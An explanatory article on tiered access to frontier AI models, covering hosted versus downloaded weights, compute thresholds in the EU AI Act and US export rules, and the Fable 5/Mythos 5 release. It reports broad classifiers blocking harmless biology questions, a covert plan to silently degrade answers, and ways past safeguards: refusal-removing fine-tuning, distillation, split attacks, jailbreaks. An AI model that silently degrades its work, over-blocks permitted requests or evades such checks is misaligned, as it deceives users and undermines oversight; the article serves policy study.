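# Tiered access to powerful AI models: general-purpose systems and the narrow products derived from them

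## What an access tier is and what it is meant to separate

An access tier is a set of users who get a specified AI model, with specified safeguards, under specified conditions. Developers set up tiers for their most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks well and which other firms can build into many products. A model that programs well enough to repair a bank's software may also be able to break into it. Tiers give the developer an option between releasing such a model to everyone and not releasing it at all. Most people get a limited version, and a smaller group, whose identity and purposes the developer has checked, gets a less limited one.

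### Weights, hosting and the ways to change a model

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned and fit in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and the necessary hardware can run the model and alter it. The hardware is a real barrier for large models but hardly one for small models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, even with the weights stored at reduced precision, while a small model derived from the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer.

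Under hosted access, the model file stays on the provider's computers. The user types into a web page, or connects a program through an application programming interface (API), and receives only the output. The provider can log each request, filter it and cut the user off. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains the difference by noting that a model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use without seeing how it is made. He compares hosted use to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

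Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights and costs far less than training from scratch, so it is a convenient way to turn a general-purpose parent model into a product for one field, or to undo the developer's precautions.

Some of those precautions, or safeguards, are built into the model, and others are separate from it. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. In a plan from October 2024 that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers for its hosted models: controls on who gets access, classifiers that work in real time, slower classifiers that review outputs afterwards, and a procedure for patching jailbreaks (tricks for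 getting past a model's safeguards) when they are discovered. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers and can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer can use it to make a small, cheap derivative. An outsider with only hosted access can also use it, by sending many queries and training a model on the answers. This is one reason providers limit how many queries a user may send.

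### Who, which model, and in what form

An access tier specifies who the user is, which model or derivative that user gets, and in what form. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) similarly divides access into the groups that receive it, the parts of the model a developer shares (weights, code, training data, outputs) and the "access style", meaning what the recipient may do with each part. This scheme takes the model as given. When a developer offers several versions of one parent model with different safeguards, the tier also has to specify the version.

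In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) call the full set of tiers for one model an access regime. In their example, a government safety institute gets the weights, trusted researchers can fine-tune the model through an API, and the public gets a chat window.

The form of access matters as much as the choice of user because it determines what the provider can still do after granting access. The table shows the main forms, following Shevlane's account and Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

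| Form | What the user can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries | Send inputs and read outputs | Log, filter and limit requests; change the rules; withdraw access |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train a modified version that stays on the provider's computers | Vet each proposed modification, and monitor use as with hosted queries |
| Downloaded weights | Run, inspect, retrain and copy the model; disable its safeguards | Set licence terms, with no direct view of use and no means of recalling copies |

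Solaiman treats the choice between gated and public access as separate from the form of access, so a developer can limit a download to approved people just as it can limit an API. She considers gated downloads unreliable because an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague and the developer may never find out, but she grants that gating still creates a barrier.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that the risk of malicious use grows with access. This conclusion is based on working groups, a survey and interviews, so it reflects informed judgement rather than measured harm. Kembery and colleagues warn that placing access on a single scale can suggest a linear relation between access and what people can do with a model, when the effect may vary by component and field.

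### From staged release to trusted access

Accounts of tiered access usually start with OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. The company had trained this text-writing model in four sizes, and it published them over nine months, smallest first: 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the company feared the model would be misused for fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. Four research organisations became partners to study the larger models, and received either the model itself under a non-commercial agreement or a secure interface to it.

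By the end of the staged release, OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse, and also that withholding the weights delayed others for only a limited time. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had each replicated GPT-2 independently, and the Brown group published its version. The staging controlled when people got the model more than it separated safe uses from dangerous ones. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access for this reason, since the small models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing stopped users from modifying them.

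He uses "structured access" for a different approach, in which the developer controls how users interact with the model and gives them nothing that would let them rebuild it. He distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around the use controls by altering or copying the model. His main example is GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which the company offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI sorted proposed applications into those that were generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those that were forbidden, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case. A developer could also make an application narrow by wrapping each question in a template whose worked examples show the model answering mathematics questions and declining everything else.

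This arrangement lets a few companies decide who may use the models and for what. Shevlane acknowledges this but doubts that open release would spread power as its advocates suppose, because it lets people use the model without giving them a say in how others use it. He wants governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have written the criteria for their own programmes.

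The idea then passed into developers' safety frameworks, which commit companies to precautions as their models become more capable. OpenAI's 2023 framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties, but Kembery and Reed objected that it had no criteria for deciding who counted as one. In October 2024 Anthropic proposed a tiered system that would judge a partner on its overall trustworthiness and the benefit of its intended use, so that vetting would make up for the safeguards the company relaxed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that any version with reduced safeguards for "trusted users" had other controls that gave equivalent assurance. (Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026.) The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* filled part of the gap that Kembery and Reed had noticed. It lists identity checks,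 established customer relationships and measures against banned users who open new accounts, and it allows query limits, fine-tuning rights and even the release of weights to vary by actor.

The programmes of 2026 put these plans into practice, mostly in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February, announced a pilot scheme for security professionals. Two months later, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) described graduated tiers in which stronger or more permissive models come with stricter vetting, monitoring and security commitments. Anthropic was more restrictive at first. It showed its Mythos model to a small group of partners in April and later extended access to several hundred infrastructure-focused organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable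 5*. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had initially considered the model too dangerous to release.

### Two opposite arrangements

A developer can restrict access to either the general-purpose model or a narrower version of it. If it restricts the general-purpose model, it can still give everyone a limited version. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with cybersecurity and biology requests diverted to another model, and released the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.

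A developer can make its general-purpose model public and restrict a specialist version. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, general users get models with default safeguards, while security teams can apply for models that are more capable at cyber work or less likely to refuse it.

Where a failure would do harm depends on which version is restricted. When the public has the limited version, the concern is residual capability, meaning what that version can still be made to do outside its stated use. When the specialist version is restricted, the concern is the people given access to it. A specialised model is not necessarily safer, since one built for security work can be more dangerous than its general-purpose parent because it is better at that work.

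### The argument for tiers

The case for either arrangement rests on four premises.

1. Separability: the developer can remove or block the dangerous capability and leave the useful one.
2. Checkability: tests can show that the separation has worked.
3. Sorting: the developer can tell which users should have the fuller version.
4. Durability: the limits hold after release.

If all four are true, the public gets most of the benefit of a powerful model, and only people who will not abuse its dangerous capabilities have access to them.

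Shevlane doubts that beneficial uses can be separated from harmful ones when the developer hands over the software itself. The same know-how has many applications, and he sees no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough only for the beneficial ones. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could produce no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the chatbot. Hosting the model reduces the problem, because the provider can allow or refuse particular uses, but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's own example is a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which may come from someone who plans to fix them or someone who plans to exploit them. If separation fails, the limited version is either nearly as dangerous as the model it derives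 from or not much use, and safety depends more on who is given access.

A test can show that a model is able to complete an attack, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is unable to, because better prompting might have succeeded. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the best available supporting software, and still regards any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Without a reliable check, a developer may not know whether it has succeeded in separating the capabilities, so the prudent response would be to release only in a form that it can later withdraw.

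Vetting can mistakenly admit an attacker, who then gets fuller capability with fewer safeguards than the public faces, which is worse than having no tier. It can also turn away a defender, who then loses the protection the tier was meant to provide. OpenAI raises this second problem in arguing against limiting strong cyber models to a very small number of approved partners, and notes that many small hospitals and water utilities could not operate such models themselves. It proposes to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. This would extend the benefit to more defenders, but it would also add organisations whose staff and systems the developer has to trust.

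Limits on access may not last. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted version, intending to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 policy that its safeguards might be unable to pass their tests if it released the weights, or if untrusted users could fine-tune without supervision. Limits on one company's model also do not restrict its rivals' models. OpenAI expects that advanced cyber capability will almost certainly become available worldwide, whatever it does with its own tiers. If the limits do not last, a tier only gives approved users earlier access, which may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to patch their systems.

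The premises do not all have to be equally strong. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer may close off a route to harm with one or more of three claims: that users cannot extract the capability, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people admitted will not misuse it. A developer can therefore compensate for an imperfect separation with close monitoring, and for a permissive model with careful vetting. Most of this flexibility depends on the provider hosting the model. Once the weights leave the provider's computers, nobody monitors the requests and a vetted user can pass the file to an unvetted one. The argument then depends almost entirely on whether the dangerous capability is missing from the weights and hard to put back.

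## When a model is general-purpose, narrow or a derivative

A developer may call a product narrow because of the data it was trained on, the tasks it can do, or the job it is sold for. A product is often narrow in one of these ways but not the others. The tasks matter most for setting an access tier, since someone who wants to misuse a model can ignore what it is sold for. They are also the hardest to establish, so European and American regulators have relied heavily on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate before training the model.

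### Three meanings of "narrow"

A model is narrow in its training data if the developer trained it on one kind of data, such as protein sequences. It is narrow in capability if it does only a few things well, regardless of the prompt. It is narrow in intended use if the developer designs, documents and licenses it for one job.

A speech transcriber can be trained on broad data and still have a narrow capability. Its training recordings may cover every subject people talk about, but it only turns speech into text, so a spoken request for an essay produces a transcript of the request.

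Coding models are broader than their name suggests. Many can also answer questions unrelated to software, because developers often build them on general language models and because code comes with comments, manuals and discussion in ordinary language. Programming is also useful in other fields, since a program can run a laboratory instrument or attack a network.

A genome model learns from DNA sequences and cannot hold a conversation. But within biology, it may be able to estimate a mutation's effect and propose new sequences, even if its developer did not train it separately for either task.

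A medical assistant built on a chatbot may be narrow only in its intended use. The company that sells it may have trained the model further on medical examples, instructed it to discuss only health, and added a filter for other topics. The model can still write code or explain chemistry, so a user who gets past the instruction and the filter has something close to the parent model. The GPT-3 application that answered only mathematics questions was narrow in the same way.

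| Product | Training data | Capability | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | Speech on many subjects, with transcripts | One task | Narrow |
| Coding model | Mostly code, with much ordinary language | Broad within software, often beyond it | Narrow |
| Genome model | DNA sequences | Several tasks within biology | Biological research |
| Medical assistant on a chatbot | Very broad, plus medical examples | Broad | Narrow |

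### Why a narrow model can be dangerous

How much harm a model can do depends on which tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and whether an attacker could do the same tasks without it. The number of tasks is a poor guide to harm, because a specialised security model may be harmful even though it is as narrow as a chess program, which is harmless however strong it is.

Biology is the usual example. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons by giving them protocols and troubleshooting advice. Such a model combines specialist data with the ability to explain things in words. A model trained only on genomes could not explain a laboratory procedure to a novice,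 so any danger would come from the sequences it designs for someone who already knows how to make them. Some developers leave viral genomes out of the training data for this reason.

Conversely, a general-purpose model may do hundreds of tasks without doing any well enough to help an attacker. It may also be no better than models that anyone can download. The Bureau of Industry and Security left models below its threshold uncontrolled partly for this second reason. It considered some of their capabilities concerning, but expected controls to be ineffective because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. On this reasoning, a model can stop being worth restricting once similar models are widely available, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

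### The European test for a general-purpose model

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of systems by other companies. The definition applies regardless of how the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

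This definition is about capability, but it gives a developer no way to check whether its own model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July of that year, supply an indicator. The Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities that a general-purpose model must have. It instead presumes that a model is general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

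- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs;
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The indicator includes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Text includes computer code, so a large coding model meets the second condition.

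For a common design of language model, the guidelines give an approximate formula for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counted each time the model processes them. The 10²³ threshold is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

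This number follows size only loosely, as two of the European Commission's reference models show. One with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and falls below the line, while another with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, used about 1.3 × 10²³ and falls above it. The position of the line also depended partly on which models the Commission chose as references. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, records that the Commission first proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller reference models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

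The indicator is only a presumption, and capability can override it in both directions. The European Commission gives eight examples of specialised models with 10²⁴ FLOP of training, ten times the threshold, that are still not general-purpose if they can do only a narrow set of tasks competently:

- transcribing speech;
- generating speech from text;
- increasing the resolution of images;
- filling in damaged or missing parts of images;
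- playing chess or video games;
- modelling weather or physical systems;
- generating music from prompts and lyrics;
- generating sound effects.

The chess and weather models fail the indicator anyway if they produce none of the listed outputs. The Commission treats the other six as meeting it but excludes them because of what they can do. In exceptional cases, a smaller model can also count as general-purpose if it has broad abilities.

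The guidelines do not mention genome models, but the same reasoning probably excludes most of them. A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion DNA letters, would exceed the threshold, since the formula gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP if each letter counts as a token. But DNA letters are not language in the Commission's sense, and the model's tasks all lie in one field.

The medical assistant, by contrast, contains a general-purpose model, and selling the app only to clinics does not make that model narrow. The European Commission considers that a company places a general-purpose model on the market when it first offers the model inside a chatbot or phone app, and that the duties attached to the model continue alongside any attached to the finished product.

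The Act has a separate class for the most dangerous models, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A general-purpose model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Adding safeguards, such as a strict classifier, does not remove a model from the class, because the European Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

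The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to general-purpose models. A genome model too specialised to count as general-purpose would therefore fall outside these duties, even if it could help design a pathogen. Other laws might still apply to it.

The guidelines set out how the European Commission intends to enforce the Act, with fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the content in July 2025, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), an entry on an Italian legal site, dates the formal enactment to November.

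### When a European derivative becomes a new model

Whether a derivative counts as a separate model depends mainly on who makes it. The European Commission generally treats a derivative made by the original provider as the same model. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large training run that builds its general abilities, and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Two versions of one parent with different safeguards would therefore be one model, and the provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing it throughout its lifecycle. It is less clear whether a small model that the provider trains from scratch on the parent's outputs, a form of distillation, is a separate model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, but a separate large training run might count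 as the start of a new model.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a firm wants to make a medical assistant from a downloadable model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The original training took

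6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The firm fine-tunes the model on 2 billion tokens of medical text, which takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

This is 1/2,500 of the threshold. If the firm trains all the parameters, their number cancels out of the comparison, so the firm would become a provider only if it used more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount. It may still have duties as the seller of a medical product.

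A firm that does not know the original model's compute, and cannot estimate it, uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. If the firm in the example trained the model on 100 billion tokens, it would use 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is far below the ordinary threshold but above the lower fallback of about 3.3 × 10²². Its status would then depend on whether the original developer had published enough for the firm to estimate the original compute.

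A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the new one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the European Commission. The Commission makes the modifier responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risk. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, it may be unclear who modified it, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding.

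The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. The criterion therefore misses the modifications of most concern for tiered access, such as fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, which may take very little compute. The criterion is only an indicator, and the underlying rule covers any significant change in systemic risk. A regulator could still argue that a small modification was enough, but would have to identify the case by other means.

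### The American control on model weights

The United States approached the question through export law. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added the weights of advanced AI models to its list of controlled items, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and the bureau would refuse by default unless the destination was one of 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or those partners receive weights in most of the world, excluding Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, if they met security conditions. The rule added no restrictions on use through apps or APIs, so providers could choose to let foreign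 customers query models whose weights those customers could not receive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights. It judged that the benefits of open models, including independent safety research and products from small companies, outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model that had reached 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted closed models whose training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model, reasoning that nobody would divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. The effective threshold would therefore rise above 10²⁶ operations once a developer needed more than that to match the best open model.

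The rule also had to cover derivatives of open models, because a company could download published weights, train them further and keep the result private. It allowed the company to add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be the fixed 2 × 10²⁵, because 25% would be only 1.5 × 10²⁵. If it took 2 × 10²⁶, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵. An ordinary medical or legal product made from an open model would use a tiny fraction of either amount.

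Export law also covers transfers that never cross a border. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This matters to AI developers because they employ many foreign engineers, some of whom work directly with weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted people who worked for organisations with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in the United States or one of the listed partners. An Indian engineer at an American developer could therefore work with controlled weights without a licence, but the same engineer at an Indian company's American office might need one.

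Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the new requirements, but the Commerce Department announced earlier that month that it was withdrawing the framework. The 10²⁶ threshold was therefore never tested in practice, and there is no record of licence decisions from which to judge whether it would have covered the right models.

### The 2020 control on one narrow tool

Five years earlier, the same agency had controlled exports of one type of AI software because of what it did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain programs for analysing satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. The stated reasons for such controls are that an item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies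 them.

The entry contained no compute threshold. It applied to software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, for this work. The software also had to do all of the following:

1. let the user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, on screen, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
2. standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples;
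3. train the network on both sets of examples;
4. use the trained network to find the same kind of object in other images, by matching rotational patterns.

An exporter could check a product against this list without estimating anything. The precision also made the control easy to avoid, since a program that skipped the rotation step or lacked a graphical interface fell outside the definition. The control applied more clearly to the software used to make a specialised model than to the model itself, because a file holding only the finished network would not seem to meet the conditions on collecting examples and training. A general-purpose model that could recognise vehicles in a satellite photograph would also fall outside the control, because nobody had specially designed it for that purpose.

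The Bureau of Industry and Security had put the software in a temporary class, where an item loses its special control after a year unless the government extends the entry or moves the item to a permanent one. The bureau planned to propose the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) reports an extension to January 2022.

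The 2020 control described a specific function, so it would have missed a general-purpose model that acquired the same ability by accident. A regulator can write such a precise description only if it already knows what the dangerous function is. The 2025 control used a compute threshold, which covers large models whatever their purpose but misses small specialised tools. The biological model that the Bureau of Industry and Security cited as a danger in 2025 would have needed a licence only if its training had reached 10²⁶ operations.

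### How well compute and intended use identify a risky derivative

Compute is a good first filter because developers budget it before they start training and because, for models built from scratch with similar methods, more compute generally means more capability. The European Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true figure and can require a provider to notify it before training is finished. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited research linking compute to capability, but noted that closed-model developers had found algorithms that got more capability from the same compute. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models as methods improve.

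Compute works much less well for derivatives, and worst for distillation. Imagine a parent with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. By the formula, its training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for both the EU's systemic-risk presumption and the American threshold. Another company pays for access and has the parent write 2 trillion tokens of text, on which it trains a new model with 8 billion parameters. That training takes

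6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.6 × 10²² FLOP,

which is 1,250 times less than the parent's and just below the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model of any kind.

For the systemic-risk presumption, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate training text that is not publicly available, but not the compute used to train the parent model that generated it. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text adds roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total is still less than half the 10²⁵ threshold. The American rule would probably have excluded the compute used to generate the text as well, since its definition of operations left out collecting and curating training data.

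The smaller model would probably be weaker than its parent in most respects, so a regulator could reasonably treat it more lightly. But the regulator can't tell from the compute figure which abilities it has acquired. If the parent's text was mostly about finding software vulnerabilities, the small model might be quite good at that and poor at everything else.

A compute threshold can also err in the opposite direction, by controlling a model that its developer has made safer. If the developer of a model covered by 4E091 had retrained it until it could no longer help with biology, the extra training would have added to the operation count, and the derivative would have remained subject to export controls however well the removal had worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security described an exemption for models less powerful than the best open model, but the legal note compared operations,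 so a weakened derivative of a very large model might not have qualified. Under that rule, a developer that wanted to export a limited version had more reason to distil a small model than to remove the dangerous knowledge from a large one.

Intended use has a different weakness, which is that it is little guide to residual capability. It shows what a developer has designed and tested the product for, which is useful to a hospital choosing a medical assistant. A licence that limits a downloadable model to one purpose gives the developer grounds to sue someone who breaks it, but it doesn't change the weights. Such a licence may also add to the provider's duties under the AI Act. The European Commission allows open models without systemic risk to skip some documentation, but not if the licence limits them to research or non-commercial use. It accepts identity checks before a download and proportionate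 restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public. However, the recipient must remain free to pass the model on, so the identity check applies only to the first person who obtains it.

The European Commission and the Bureau of Industry and Security both treated compute as a stand-in for capability and said they might use better measures later. The Commission mentioned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the Bureau already used an aggregate of them to decide which open model was the most advanced. But an average score would be a poor way to judge a narrow derivative. A specialised cyber model could have a lower average score than the best open model but be much better at breaking into computers. A regulator would therefore need results for the dangerous task itself, from testers who had tried hard to get the model to perform it.

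## One model behind two sets of safeguards

The cheapest way to make a derivative is to leave the weights unchanged. The developer trains one model, keeps it on its own computers and runs it behind stricter safeguards for the public than for vetted users. The developer doesn't need a second training run and can later adjust either set of safeguards without changing the model.

The most prominent example of one model with two sets of safeguards is Anthropic's release of Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. In their system card (a report on testing that accompanies a release), Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations with the same weights. Anthropic charged the same price for both at launch. It also planned a third configuration for biologists, which would keep the cyber safeguards but remove the biology and chemistry ones.

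This method does not remove any dangerous capabilities. The model behind Fable 5 can do everything that Mythos 5 can, so the separation depends on the provider recognising dangerous requests as they arrive.

### What happens to a request

Fable 5, which users can select in Anthropic's chat app, and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Either may decline a dangerous request because of its refusal training, but they differ in their safety classifiers. Fable 5's new classifiers look for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building advanced AI models.

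If no classifier triggers, the programmer gets Fable 5's answer. If one does, the app passes the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the programmer. For companies that connect their own software through the API, Anthropic instead blocks the request by default and returns a code for the reason. The company can then try another model or opt in to an automatic hand-over.

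The hand-over makes the classifier's mistakes less serious. Someone with a harmless request still gets a competent answer, while an attacker gets only what the weaker model can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. According to the system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

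Anthropic also requires all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' cloud services, and promises not to train new models on the data. A classifier that looks at one exchange may miss an attack split into many innocent-looking requests. Reviewers who can see the whole series are more likely to find it.

Willison (2026) drew attention to a launch safeguard that Anthropic said it would apply without telling the user. For requests about developing advanced AI models, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, instead of having it refuse or hand the request to another model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user of such a system cannot tell whether a poor answer is due to the model's limits or a hidden safeguard.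 By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed the system card to describe an ordinary hand-over to an Opus model.

### The safety margin

In cybersecurity, harmful and harmless requests often look alike. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published the four categories it trains its cyber classifiers to sort requests into.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
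|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit these tasks to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
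| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The blocked requests in the last two rows make up what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company sets the classifier to let through only requests that look very clearly safe, knowing that this will block many that are probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Because most users are honest, blocking slightly more malicious requests can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose a provider receives a million requests about security, 1,000 of them malicious. At one setting, the classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and blocks 2% of the others, so it misses 50 malicious requests and blocks about 20,000 harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it catches 99% and blocks 10% of the others, which stops 40 more malicious requests and about 80,000 more harmless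 ones.

The margin is also meant to limit the harm from small jailbreaks. When it is wide, an attacker has to get further past the boundary before reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets the user something inside the margin, which the classifier should have blocked but which was unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

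At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure counts every hand-over, including justified ones, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and not a false-positive rate. An average across all users also hides large differences between fields.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test from soon after the launch, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 in virology. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. With 15 questions per subject, the rates are rough, but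 Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The computer-security result fits Anthropic's categories, under which educational questions are benign and only requests to carry out a task are blocked.

Anthropic had a reason to make its biology safeguards broad. It had tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, which is useful for designing gene therapies. Although Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models for the task, they outperformed specialised protein models. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus, and the company was no longer confident that blocking a short list of weapons questions was enough.

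Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on what users would otherwise have had. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that the public was never going to get Mythos 5, so without Fable 5, which hands over to Opus 5% of the time, users would have had Opus for everything. This argument is good for most users but weaker for biologists and security workers, because for much of their work Fable 5 was little better than the model they already had.

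### Release, recall and shutdown

Anthropic released both versions on 9 June 2026, after tests whose results are known mainly from its own account. An outside bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An external partner made single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic told users at launch that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch.

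Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned the US government that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and that the NSA replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

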